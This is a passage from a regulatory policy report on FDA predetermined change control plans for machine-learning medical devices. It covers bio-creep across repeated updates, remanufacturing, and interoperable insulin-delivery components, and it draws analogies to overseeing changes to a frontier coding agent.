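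The pneumothorax case shows that a plan does not cover an unlisted change, even if the change produces good results. It also suggests that plans may be of limited help with new prediction tasks, which Wu and colleagues found companies reported far more often than retraining. Plans are well suited to retraining, but a new diagnostic task will often involve a new indication, which FDA is generally reluctant to approve in advance.

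The other cases draw similar lines:

- A program that analyses skin lesions may move to two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specifications. It may not start using thermal images or offer its analysis directly to patients without a new submission. FDA notes that a version for patients would bring many risks that the plan had not considered.
- An ultrasound program may improve its accuracy at detecting abnormalities in the shoulder, as its plan specifies. The manufacturer still needs a new submission to claim better performance in a subset of children, even though the device's indications already include them.
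- An imaging system sold with a drug may process images 20% faster if its accuracy stays above the agreed level. A new patient population or a different dose of the drug requires another review.

The laboratory analyser in FDA's ordinary flowchart needed review when a shorter chemical reaction made it 20% faster. The extra speed could affect accuracy in both that example and the imaging system's, but the imaging system's manufacturer had agreed with FDA beforehand how it would check accuracy.

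These cases are simplified, and FDA warns that a real plan would need much more detail. Most of their performance figures are placeholders, such as a sensitivity of "x%". The cases show which kinds of change belong in a plan, but they give little help with the harder question of how much improvement to require or how much loss to allow.

### Breaking or changing the plan

FDA calls it a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its authorised plan. Deviations can include problems with data or retraining and failure to meet the acceptance criteria. A deviation would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", even if nobody has contaminated it or printed a false name on it. Companies may not sell such a device across state lines, and FDA can respond by seeking its seizure or a court injunction.

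A company can skip a planned update, or file a new submission for it, without deviating from its plan. It may also make minor changes that never needed FDA's review. It risks violating the law mainly if it releases a significant change that the plan does not cover or that did not go through the agreed steps. If a company considers its departure from the plan insignificant, FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the departure with the agency.

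FDA expects most revisions to the plan itself to need a new marketing submission, because the plan authorises important modifications in advance and relaxing a test or adding a modification could significantly affect safety. The manufacturer should summarise the revisions and, where practical, mark them up against the authorised text. If the device has changed little, FDA will concentrate on the revised plan. Some revisions can go through the shorter Special 510(k) if well-established methods exist to evaluate them. IMDRF notes that some countries may allow minor revisions without another authorisation.

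A plan thus gives a manufacturer freedom only as far as the manufacturer can predict how it will develop its software. If, a year after authorisation, the mole program's maker finds a better way to measure performance, it must either keep using the old method or go back to FDA.

### Versions and labels

Each plan has a title and version number, which FDA cites in its authorisation letter. This prevents disputes over which draft FDA accepted, since a plan may go through several during review. When the manufacturer later files a submission for some other change, it should summarise the changes it has already made under the plan. FDA does not intend to judge those changes again, but it needs to know how they have altered the device before it can assess the new change.

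Section 515C also restricts the use of changed devices as predicates. A competitor that wants to compare its product with a device that has a plan must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as a predicate only after it has gone through its own submission. Without this rule, a manufacturer could base a 510(k) on a version whose test results FDA had never examined.

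FDA also recommends that the label state that the device has an authorised plan, so that users know updates may change its performance, its inputs or how they should use it. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, the evidence for the change and the device's current performance. The label should not mention planned changes that the manufacturer has not yet made. Otherwise, a doctor might read that the mole program works with a new phone and use that phone before the manufacturer has updated the program for it.

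FDA also wants the public summary of each authorisation to outline the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outsiders can therefore learn roughly what FDA has agreed to, but may not see the details that determine how demanding a plan is.

### Automatic and local updates

The description of modifications must state how often the manufacturer expects to update the device and whether the updates will be manual or automatic. In a manual update, a person reviews or approves the change, or carries out some step of it. In an automatic update, the software makes the change itself. An automatically updated device could learn continuously from new patients, and the ordinary rules handle this kind of adaptive algorithm poorly.

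FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but makes no general promise to accept them. It describes them as more complex, advises manufacturers to discuss them with the agency before filing, and suggests limiting how far the software may change itself. For example, the mole program might be allowed to make weekly adjustments, within a fixed range, to the score at which it flags a mole, but not to change the rest of the model.

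The manufacturer must also say whether an update will be global (the same for every device on the market) or local (different for particular hospitals or patients). Local updates could avoid the trade-off between hospitals that Wu and colleagues found with chest X-rays, because each hospital could keep the version that suited its patients.

The drawback of local adaptation is that there are more versions to test and monitor. A mole program adapted separately for 200 clinics could exist in 200 versions, and good average performance might hide a few bad ones. FDA wants the plan to explain which local conditions justify a different version, and wants labels to include site-specific changes. IMDRF advises manufacturers to consider carefully how local and global changes interact. For instance, a global update could undo an adjustment that a clinic had made to suit an old camera.

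The coding agent's memory resembles an automatic, local update, because each customer's agent saves different notes. Under FDA's approach, the developer would have to limit what the memory may change and test the agent within those limits before release.

### Similar plans in other countries

FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five guiding principles, which MHRA published as *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to MD+DI's *5 Guiding Principles for Predetermined Change Control Plans in MLMDs*, they build on an earlier joint document about good machine learning practice, especially its principle on monitoring models after release.

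The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published its own document in August 2026. Under its five principles, a plan should be focused and bounded, be based on a risk assessment, be supported by evidence, be transparent to users and cover the product's whole life. IMDRF uses almost the same three parts as FDA, though it calls the modification protocol a "change plan". Its document covers medical software with or without AI and imposes no legal requirements.

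Japan has had a comparable scheme, often known as IDATEN, since 2020. The regulator confirms a manufacturer's plan for improvements, and the manufacturer then notifies the regulator of each change instead of applying for another approval. In the US, the manufacturer of a 510(k) device records the change in its own files, so FDA may not learn of it until the next submission or inspection. Notification takes the manufacturer some time, but it keeps the regulator up to date on what is on the market.

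In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans to EU device law, which is separate from the EU's AI Act. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess higher-risk devices in Europe, would usually review the plans, rather than a government agency.

A plan written for one country may not work unchanged in another. As IMDRF points out, countries differ over which changes need a new submission, and therefore which changes belong in a plan. Some countries do not yet accept plans, and some may not allow local updates. A manufacturer that sells the same program worldwide may have to hold back an update in one country after releasing it in another.

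## Can many small permitted changes add up to a large one?

Under a PCCP, a manufacturer can release a series of updates without FDA seeing the test results for any of them. Each update may be slightly worse than the one before and still meet its acceptance criteria, so after enough updates the device could be much worse than the one FDA authorised.

### Testing for an acceptable loss

Suppose the maker of the mole program retrains it to reduce false alarms and wants to show that it still catches enough cancers. The company can't prove that the new version catches exactly as many as the old one, because a test on a limited number of photographs always leaves some uncertainty. Finding "no significant difference" between the versions isn't enough either, because a small test will often miss even a large difference.

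A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it would accept, such as 3 percentage points of sensitivity. It must then assume that the new version is worse by at least that much until the evidence rules this out.

For example, the cleared version might catch 90% of cancers and the retrained one 89%. With a large set of photographs, the company might conclude that the true change is between a loss of 2.5 points and a gain of 0.5. The new version would pass, because even a loss of 2.5 points is within the margin. With fewer photographs, the range might run from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 4, and the new version would fail despite having the same score of 89%.

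Choosing a margin means judging how much loss to accept in exchange for other benefits. A margin of zero would block an update that halved false alarms but missed one more cancer in a thousand. A wide margin would allow updates that harm patients. Even a margin that is reasonable for one update may be too wide for a long series of them.

### How small losses accumulate

Suppose the mole program's maker updates it every six months and compares each version only with the one before. Each update loses 2 points of sensitivity, which is within the 3-point margin, so every version correctly passes its test. After ten updates over five years, sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 70%. Of every 1,000 patients with cancer, the original program missed 100 and the latest misses 300.

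Small permitted changes can add up to a large decline in quality, a problem statisticians call bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials. If researchers show only that each new drug is nearly as good as the last one, they may eventually accept a drug that is much worse than the first. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon argue that the risk is greater for software because companies can change it quickly and easily.

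A company could propose a series of worse versions without meaning to. Feng and colleagues suggest that it might want a simpler or cheaper program that uses fewer measurements, or might repeatedly fit its model too closely to the training data. Requiring each update to improve at least one measure does not solve the problem. One update might lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity, the share of harmless moles that the program correctly clears. The next might lose 2.5 points of specificity and gain 1.25 points of sensitivity. Each update may seem acceptable alone, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

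Repeated testing also raises the chance that at least one unacceptable update passes by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, an update whose true loss is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing. If a company tests twenty such updates independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). The chance would be lower for updates well beyond the margin, which are easier to catch.

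Better data reduce these mistakes but do not prevent bio-creep. With a perfect test, the company would reject all twenty unacceptable updates, but it would still approve the ten updates that each lose 2 points if it compared each version only with the one before it.

### Six ways to approve updates

Feng and colleagues simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program, and compared six policies for approving them. A new version was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 points and at least one of them improved. They ran each simulation 50 times.

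Four of the policies are simple. "Fixed" keeps the original version permanently, and "Blind" approves everything. "Reset" compares each proposal with the last approved version, and "Baseline" compares it with the original. Reset and Baseline both use tests at the 5% level, without adjusting for the number of tests.

The other two policies limit errors over the whole series. The first, BAC, is named after the "bad approval count", the expected number of bad approvals within a set period. An approval counts as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so this measure covers both bio-creep and unlucky test results. BAC works as follows:

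1. The company tests each proposal against every approved version, from the oldest to the newest, and stops at the first failure. Because a proposal must pass every comparison, the company can run each one at the same error level.
2. The tests for each proposal use up part of an error allowance. In the simulations, the allowance was 0.2 expected bad approvals over 15 rounds of updates. If the proposals share it equally, each gets roughly 1%, so the company needs stronger evidence than under the usual 5% level.
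3. Once a proposal's tests are old enough to fall outside the 15-round window, their share of the allowance becomes available again. Without this step the allowance would eventually run out, and the company could approve nothing more.

The second policy, BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios"), makes the same comparisons but allows a company more bad approvals as it achieves real improvements. An approved version becomes a "benchmark" if tests show it is better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits bad approvals in proportion to the number of benchmarks. Feng and colleagues chose not to count ordinary approvals because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

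The results depended heavily on what the company proposed:

| Policy | Final sensitivity when proposals keep getting worse | Final sensitivity when proposals improve and decline in turn | Average sensitivity when retraining on growing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
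| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first simulation, the company kept making the kind of trade described above. Under Reset, it got about nine updates approved and lost 7 points each of sensitivity and specificity. Under BAC and BABR, it got about one update approved and lost about 1 point of sensitivity.

Comparison with the original prevented most of this loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately got worse and better. By then, the program was so much better than the original that it could lose much of its gain and still pass. Baseline approved 42 updates on average and ended 5 points below Reset, BAC and BABR.

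Stricter approval delays improvements. When the company retrained on steadily growing data, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but Blind reached that level first. In another simulation, each proposal was 4 points better than the last approved version on both measures. Average sensitivity over the period was 79% under Blind, 77% under Reset and about 75% under BAC and BABR, the two error-controlled policies, which would have left patients using a weaker program for longer.

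The simulations support using BAC or BABR when a company can't be sure its updates will be improvements, but only under fairly ideal conditions. In most of the simulations, the patients and equipment stayed the same, and in all of them the company had representative data with correct diagnoses. Feng and colleagues also found that no automatic policy could control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could review the program thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

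### When the patients change too

Feng and colleagues also tested BAC on data that changed so much that the better of two versions could later become the worse one. BAC did worse than making no updates. Final sensitivity was 63% under BAC and 77% for the original version, because some bad updates had looked good when tested.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a method that learns which approval policy to use. It combines several policies, from approving everything to approving nothing, and after each round gives more weight to those that would have done well on the latest patients. The program can also abstain from making a prediction, for a fixed penalty, in which case a doctor might examine the patient or order another test.

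This option to abstain makes the method safer. If the data change gradually enough, the company can set up the method so that the program's average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a small margin. Feng tested the method in four simulations, two with changing data and two with stable data. In each simulation, a version that chose among twelve policies did about as well as the best of four fixed policies, or better, although no fixed policy was best in every simulation.

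Feng also used two sets of real data. One contained the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019, which Feng used to simulate a company retraining a model every three months to predict deaths in hospital. The original model's loss, a measure of its errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every update gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and the learning method averaged about 0.08. Feng still considered approving every update too risky, because nobody could have known beforehand that it would work well.

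The other test was to predict star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews. A model trained on reviews from January 2008 and never updated was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars by 2018. Testing each new model against a fixed standard worked best, and the learning method did almost as well.

These experiments are encouraging but simpler than medical practice. The hospital had shifted the dates in its records to protect patients' privacy, which probably hid some of the change over time. Feng's method tracks one measure of performance, whereas a regulator would want several, including results for different groups of patients. The method also needs correct answers for a representative sample of recent cases. For the mole program, that would mean regularly getting biopsies or expert opinions even for moles it had called harmless.

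### Which version should a company compare with?

FDA's ordinary rules for 510(k) devices give some protection against bio-creep, because the manufacturer compares each changed device with the last cleared version. In archived material on an earlier draft of its guidance, FDA explained that this comparison applies however many changes the manufacturer has made without filing since that clearance. If each update to the mole program lost 2 points and its maker decided that a 2-point loss was too small to report, the maker would still find a 6-point loss when it assessed the third update.

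FDA recommends comparing each update under a PCCP with both the original device and the last modified one, which combines Baseline and Reset. This would stop the series of 2-point losses at the second update, which would be 4 points below the original. But it would not fully protect later gains. If the program's sensitivity improved from 90% to 96% and then dropped 2 points with each update, it could fall to 88% before an update failed either comparison, because 88% is still within 3 points of the original. Under BAC, the second loss would be unacceptable because it would leave the program 4 points below an approved version.

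Companies also have to retest a fixed comparison version under current conditions. If the mole program's patients become older and harder to diagnose, a new version may score lower than the original did five years ago and still be better for today's patients. The company can find out which version is better only by running both on recent photographs.

U.S. law also fixes the comparison for later devices. Under section 515C(c), a version changed under a plan cannot serve as a predicate. Without this rule, one company could let its software get worse under a plan, and a competitor could then get a new product cleared by matching the weaker version. The rule also gives competitors a stable version to compare their products with. Feng and colleagues note that companies have sometimes changed products partly to make comparison harder for their rivals.

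This protection ends once FDA clears the changed version in a later submission. FDA does not intend to reassess the earlier changes then, so a reviewer who looked mainly at the newest change could miss a gradual decline and let it carry over into the next comparison. Showing the original version's results alongside the current ones would make the decline much easier to notice.

### Long chains in practice

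Some medical devices have been changed many times. Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim studied PMA supplements for cardiac implants in *JAMA* in 2014. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) report in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* that estimates of the median number of supplements per original approval range from 6.5 to more than 50. Researchers have worried that the latest version of such a device may have little in common with the one FDA first approved.

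Two cardiac leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, show why accumulated changes matter. FDA approved Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St Jude Medical's Riata as supplements to devices from the mid-1990s, each of which had at least 80 supplements by 2012. Riata went through the route for minor design changes. Dubin and colleagues report that both leads failed at high rates and were linked to multiple deaths. The leads were recalled in 2007 and 2011, after surgeons had implanted them in hundreds of thousands of patients worldwide.

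Dubin and colleagues also followed 373 devices that received premarket approval between 2008 and 2019, along with 10,776 supplements that FDA approved by the end of 2021. Manufacturers recalled 97 of the devices at least once. Each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious kind of recall. These estimates are adjusted for whether the device was cardiovascular and how many supplements had required clinical data.

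The link does not prove that the changes caused the recalls, because a widely used device might both receive more improvements and reveal more faults. About two-thirds of the supplements concerned manufacturing processes, such as sterilisation, and only 15% concerned design or components. FDA's records are often not enough to trace a fault to a change. In 2010, for example, FDA approved a new design for part of the HeartMate II heart pump. A serious recall in 2012 involved the same part, but the database did not link the recall to the approval.

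The evidence on supplements also does not quite show bio-creep, because the leads may have failed as a result of one bad change rather than many small losses. The study does suggest that frequent change deserves attention in itself, even when each change has gone through some form of review. Only 1.2% of the supplements were of the type that requires clinical data. After accounting for other factors, the researchers found no association between the number of these supplements and recalls, and they suggest that the clinical data may have offered some protection.

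The 510(k) route creates another kind of chain, because a newly cleared device can become the predicate for the next one. O'Reilly (2019), who helped negotiate the 1976 law, recalls in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?* that its negotiators meant substantial equivalence to be a temporary bridge between older and newer devices. Half a century later, most devices that need premarket review still use the 510(k) route.

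AI devices use recent predicates, so their chains can grow quickly. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) identified the main predicates of 155 devices that FDA cleared in 2024. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years. At that pace, a chain would gain four or five links in a decade. Of the 141 different predicates, 137 had themselves gone through a 510(k), and 50 did not use machine learning.

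Almarie and colleagues looked back only one step, so their study can't show how much performance or technology has changed over a whole chain of devices. FDA does review each device in the chain, whereas it doesn't review each update made under a PCCP. But "as safe and effective as the predicate" leaves room for small differences, and a reviewer who compares each device only with its immediate predecessor could miss how much those differences add up to.

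### When the concern is growth

The main worry about a long series of updates to a medical device is that its performance will fall, whereas with a frontier model a regulator may worry that performance will rise, at least on hazardous tasks. Small changes accumulate in a similar way in both cases, except that percentage gains multiply.

Suppose the company with the coding agent must report any change that raises the agent's performance at breaking into test computers by 20% or more. The company makes ten changes to the scaffold and tools, each raising performance by 15% over the previous version. None reaches the threshold, but together they multiply performance by about four (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05). An agent that began by completing 10 of 100 test tasks would now complete about 40.

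The result is different if the company compares every version with the baseline configuration that the regulator reviewed:

| Changes made | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 32% |
| 5 | 15% | 101% |
| 10 | 15% | 305% |

The second change already triggers a review, and splitting the work into smaller steps would not avoid one. If each change added 5%, the fourth would take the agent past 20%, and if each added 1%, the nineteenth would.

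A fixed baseline also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the company underestimates the gain from the second change, it will measure that gain again when it tests the third. With a moving baseline, the mistake becomes part of the next comparison, and the company may never discover it.

The company should test the agent with all its changes in place. A browser and a memory might each raise the agent's test score by 15% alone but by far more together, since the agent could save what it found online and use it in later attempts. Adding up the separate results would miss this, just as testing a new phone camera and a retrained model separately could miss a fault that appears only when the mole program uses both.

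The burden of proof also matters. If the company had to report only statistically significant increases, a small test would work in its favour. An agent that completes 10 of 100 independent tasks could easily complete 6 or 14 of another 100 of the same difficulty. Reliably detecting a 20% increase, from a success rate of 10% to 12%, would take several thousand tasks. A rule modelled on non-inferiority would instead make the company show that growth was below the threshold, and uncertain results would lead to a review. That would be safer but could send many harmless changes to the regulator unless the tests were large or the threshold was higher.

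The regulator would also have to decide when to replace the baseline. If each approved version became the new baseline, the same ten changes could pass through five reviews, each of a 32% increase. The regulator would at least see every step, as FDA does in a chain of 510(k)s, but it might never consider the fourfold total. Also comparing each version with the first configuration would show that total. The company would have to keep the original model, scaffold and tools in working order to run them on new tests years later.

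## What happens when someone else modifies or connects the device?

So far, this report has covered changes made by the company that holds a device's authorisation, but outsiders change devices too. Repair firms replace parts, manufacturers sell products that connect to one another, and some patients have written software to control their own insulin pumps. An integrator is in a similar position when it puts a scaffold or a browser around a model that another company trained. How device law treats outsiders depends mainly on whether they alter a finished device, supply an authorised component or supply something that isn't a medical device.

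### When a repair becomes manufacturing

FDA's *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices* (2024) distinguishes servicing someone else's device from remanufacturing it. Servicing is repair or maintenance that returns the device to the original manufacturer's specifications and intended use. Remanufacturing is any act that significantly changes a finished device's performance specifications, safety specifications or intended use. FDA generally considers a change, including an improvement, significant if it takes the device outside the original specifications, introduces a new risk or significantly modifies an existing one. FDA looks at what the firm did to the device, even if the firm calls itself a repair shop.

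The law firm behind Morgan Lewis' *FDA Clarifies Distinction Between Device Remanufacturing and Servicing in Final Guidance* (2024) notes that FDA continues to defer enforcement against independent firms that only service devices. A remanufacturer, by contrast, is legally a manufacturer. The FDA adviser Wilder (2024), in *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices, Final Guidance*, lists the duties that follow. The firm must:

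- register with FDA and list the device under its own name
- get any authorisation the changed device needs before doing the work
- report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions
- report corrections and removals, such as recalls
- run a quality system and meet the labelling rules

FDA has some evidence that the distinction between servicing and remanufacturing matters. In a 2018 report, it examined complaints and reports that blamed poor servicing for injuries and deaths, and concluded that most of them concerned remanufacturing.

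Small changes can add up to remanufacturing. In one of FDA's examples, a facility sharpens a coated steel drill that surgeons use to implant orthopaedic devices. After the first sharpening, the drill still makes a hole of the right size, so the work counts as servicing. After several more sharpenings, the coating on the cutting surface is no longer intact and the drill cuts inefficiently or destructively, so the facility has remanufactured it. FDA wants firms to compare the device with the original manufacturer's version each time, which is the fixed baseline that prevents bio-creep.

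Another example is replacing a cracked endoscope lens, which is servicing if the new lens has the same material and optical specifications. Using a lens with better optics from another FDA-cleared endoscope by the same manufacturer is remanufacturing, because the new lens has different optical specifications and significantly changes the original endoscope's performance specifications. A repair can therefore take a device outside its authorisation even if the replacement part comes from another authorised device.

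FDA is stricter about software. It lists activities that are probably not remanufacturing, including installing the original manufacturer's updates, restoring an earlier configuration, checking for malware, backing up data and managing user accounts. Other software changes by outsiders probably are remanufacturing, because they tend to affect the software's architecture and requirements, and a firm that disagrees should document its reasons. In one example, a customer service technician can view a device's status remotely, and someone adds the ability to change its settings, reset it, move it and make it deliver energy. FDA treats this as remanufacturing because the technician could now reset or move the device by accident. Only three of the guidance's examples concern software, and a device lawyer quoted in Medtech Insight's *Expert* called the guidance a missed opportunity to address it.

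Giving the coding agent a browser is similar to adding remote control. Under a comparable rule, an integrator that added one without the developer's approval would become the manufacturer of the changed agent and might need its own authorisation first. The duty would fall on whoever knows about the change, including many small firms that have never seen the developer's test results. FDA reduces this problem for repairers by recommending that manufacturers put key performance and safety specifications in the labelling. A model's developer could publish these specifications for its baseline configuration.

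An integrator could also work under the developer's authorisation. When an outside firm works on a device on the original manufacturer's behalf, the manufacturer must evaluate the work through its own quality system, and it keeps the legal responsibility.

### Authorising the parts separately

The remanufacturing rules deal with a new combination only when somebody makes one. For automated insulin delivery, FDA created rules that let manufacturers combine authorised parts without FDA reviewing every combination separately.

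People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood glucose, but too much can lower it dangerously (hypoglycaemia). An automated system has a sensor that measures glucose, software called a controller that decides the dose, and a pump that delivers the insulin. When FDA announced the first interoperable pump in February 2019, it said it had previously cleared insulin pumps as stand-alone devices or approved them as part of a single, predefined system. If there were four sensors, four pumps and four controllers on the market, FDA would have 64 possible systems to review, but only 12 components if it reviewed them separately.

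FDA created a category for each component through the De Novo route:

| Component | What it does | First authorised product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Measures glucose and sends the readings to other devices | Dexcom G6 | March 2018 |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Delivers insulin when another device commands it | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 2019 |
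| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Calculates doses and commands the pump | Tandem Control-IQ | December 2019 |

All three are in Class II, so later products can use the 510(k) route if they meet the special controls for their category. These controls let the maker of one component know what to expect from the others.

The monitor has to be accurate enough for a controller to rely on. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets numerical requirements. For example, a clinical study in adults must show with 95% confidence that more than 87% of readings are within 20% of the laboratory value. No reading in the study may be above 180 milligrams per decilitre when the true value is below 70. Such a reading could lead a controller to give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low. The monitor also may not leave gaps in its data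 that would stop a connected device from working as intended.

FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump's maker to specify how the pump pairs securely with other devices, exchanges data with them and reports its condition, including its battery and insulin levels. The pump must continue to operate safely if it receives data outside the specified limits. The maker also needs a procedure for sharing this interface specification with other companies and checking that they have implemented it correctly.

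Communication will sometimes fail, so the pump must have a safe response, such as returning to a pre-programmed delivery rate. The manufacturer must also test what happens to commands and malfunctions during the interruption. Suppose a controller commands a dose and loses contact before the pump confirms it. If the controller repeats the command when the connection returns, the patient might get twice the intended dose.

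Both the pump and the controller must log commands, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connection failures. After an overdose, investigators need to know whether the monitor gave a false reading, the controller miscalculated or the pump delivered the wrong amount. FDA treats being unable to find the source of a dosing error as a risk in itself.

The companies must also divide their responsibilities. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the controller's maker to have a plan for reaching agreement with the makers of connected devices on who will report injuries, handle complaints and investigate problems. Without such a plan, a patient's complaint could pass between three companies, each assuming another was dealing with it.

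The controller's maker must do much of the work of making the combination safe. It must provide clinical data on how the controller performs in its intended use, specify which monitors and pumps are suitable, and have a strategy for ensuring that they meet its specifications. The controller may use only monitors and pumps that FDA has cleared in the matching categories, unless FDA accepts an alternative. Its label must identify the compatible devices and configurations. FDA therefore doesn't have to review every pair, but someone still has to check that each one works.

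Regulators can also limit permission to connect. FDA has a separate product code for glucose monitors that may send readings to other devices but are not intended for automated dosing. With these monitors, the user must control any treatment decision. A regulator could similarly authorise a tool for use by an AI agent on the condition that a person approves each action.

Manufacturers still use these categories. FDA cleared Insulet's Omnipod 5 algorithm as an interoperable controller in December 2025, according to a clearance letter reproduced by Innolitics.

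A tool maker could similarly get one authorisation for a browser that meets published requirements, instead of a new one for every model that uses it. An integrator could then choose from a list of authorised tools, but would still have to test its own combination. Writing the requirements would be harder than for insulin devices. A monitor sends a controller a glucose value, which has a known range, and a wrong value has fairly predictable effects. A browser can send a model almost any text, including hostile instructions, and the model can respond in many ways. Two tools that each meet their requirements might also together let an agent do something that neither would allow alone.

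### Insulin systems built at home

Before FDA created these categories, some patients connected glucose monitors to insulin pumps with software that volunteers had written and published. OpenAPS was the first widely shared project of this kind. Loop, initially developed by Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb, was the second open-source dosing algorithm, according to a research abstract on Stanford Health Care's website. In 2019, AJMC, a managed-care publication, cited an estimate that home-built systems had attracted thousands of users.

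Unlike the complete systems that manufacturers sold with FDA approval, these home-built combinations had no manufacturer to apply for authorisation. The Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reported that FDA had generally approved the individual hardware components, but nobody had tested or cleared them for use together.

In May 2019, FDA warned patients and doctors about unauthorised diabetes devices after a patient had an insulin overdose. The patient's glucose sensor was authorised, but an unauthorised device used its own algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into glucose values, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019). RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that an unauthorised dosing system gave the patient too much insulin and that the patient needed medical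 treatment.

A controller that complied with the special controls would accept readings only from a suitable monitor, and its logs would help investigators trace the error. But one overdose among thousands of users is weak evidence of how often home-built systems cause harm, or of whether their users would have been safer without them.

The Jaeb Center for Health Research, working with clinics and the nonprofit Tidepool, collected better evidence in an observational study of the home-built Loop system. The study followed 872 people with type 1 diabetes for up to a year, including 606 who were new to Loop and 266 who already used it. The researchers collected glucose and insulin data automatically and asked participants weekly about severe hypoglycaemia and other problems.

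New users' glucose was in the target range 67% of the time before they started Loop and 73% of the time over the first six months. Their reported rate of severe hypoglycaemia fell from 181.5 episodes per 100 person-years in the three months before the study to 22.6 during it. Reviewers attributed none of the new users' episodes to Loop, but considered four of the 24 episodes among existing users to be related to it.

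The fall in severe hypoglycaemia probably overstates Loop's benefit. The study had no comparison group, and people may look for a new treatment after an unusually bad few months, so some would have improved anyway. About 5% of users had a severe episode in the first three months of the study, close to the 6% found over a similar period in a registry of ordinary diabetes clinics. The participants were also unusual, as 85% of new users had at least a bachelor's degree and 71% had a household income of $100,000 or more. People with less time or technical help might have found the system harder to set up safely.

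Even so, the study gives little evidence that the home-built system was generally dangerous. Lack of authorisation means only that no regulator has checked the combination, which may still work well. Integrators could likewise supply useful evidence about scaffolds that no regulator has reviewed, if they recorded the configuration and any failures.

### How Tidepool Loop became an authorised device

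Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would seek authorisation for a version of Loop. FDA received its 510(k) in December 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop 767 days later, on January 23, 2023 (510k Database, *K203689 Tidepool Loop*). The predicate was Control-IQ, the first device in the controller category.

FDA allowed Tidepool to use the study of the home-built system as its clinical evidence. The two versions use the same algorithm, but Tidepool added safety features, including limits on the settings a user can choose. The company therefore separately analyzed the participants who resembled its intended users. These participants had to be at least six years old, use one of two types of insulin and have kept their settings within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time.

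Only 175 of the 872 participants qualified. In this group, time in the target range rose from 62% to 70%, and severe hypoglycaemia fell from 192.0 to 42.3 episodes per 100 person-years. An integrator seeking a licence for a popular scaffold might likewise have plenty of data from actual use, but little from the configuration it was asking the regulator to authorise.

Tidepool's authorisation allows for partner devices that the company had not yet connected. In the clearance letter, reproduced by Innolitics, FDA said it had reviewed Tidepool's procedures, validation strategies and acceptance criteria for later modifications. One document covers how Tidepool will integrate and test connected devices, and another covers how it will decide whether a change needs a new submission. A change inconsistent with these documents may need a new 510(k).

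The 510(k) summary for Tidepool's app names the Dexcom G6 as a compatible monitor but does not name a pump. It allows any interoperable pump that has the required specifications and meets the criteria for software, cybersecurity, interoperability, usability, labelling and training. Tidepool may not distribute the app until those criteria are met. Tidepool's chief executive told T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation, that the company would not have to return to FDA for a new monitor or pump as long as it followed the agreed steps.

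This approach closely resembles a predetermined change control plan, but the 510k Database records that FDA did not authorise one for the device. Congress had created the legal basis for such plans less than four weeks before the clearance. Instead, FDA reviewed in advance how Tidepool would apply the ordinary 510(k) rules to new partners.

Tidepool made this easier by separating the code for each monitor or pump from the controller. It first tested the controller with simulated devices that could produce errors on demand, such as a low battery or an interrupted delivery. Each real device then had its own test plan. Tidepool also ran automated tests on every build of the software, and had more than 2,900 of them when it applied. The developer of a licensed model could similarly have a general set of tests for any tool and additional tests for each new one.

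FDA's permission did not guarantee that Tidepool would have a pump to connect to. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2023 that Medtronic had stopped work on a compatible pump system and that Insulet was concentrating on its own automated product. The only interoperable pumps then on the market had clearance to work with controllers from their own manufacturers. Reviewing components separately removes a regulatory obstacle, but a company can still refuse to work with an outsider or a competitor. An integrator would similarly depend on a model's developer for access, test information and notice of updates.

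### Parts that FDA does not regulate

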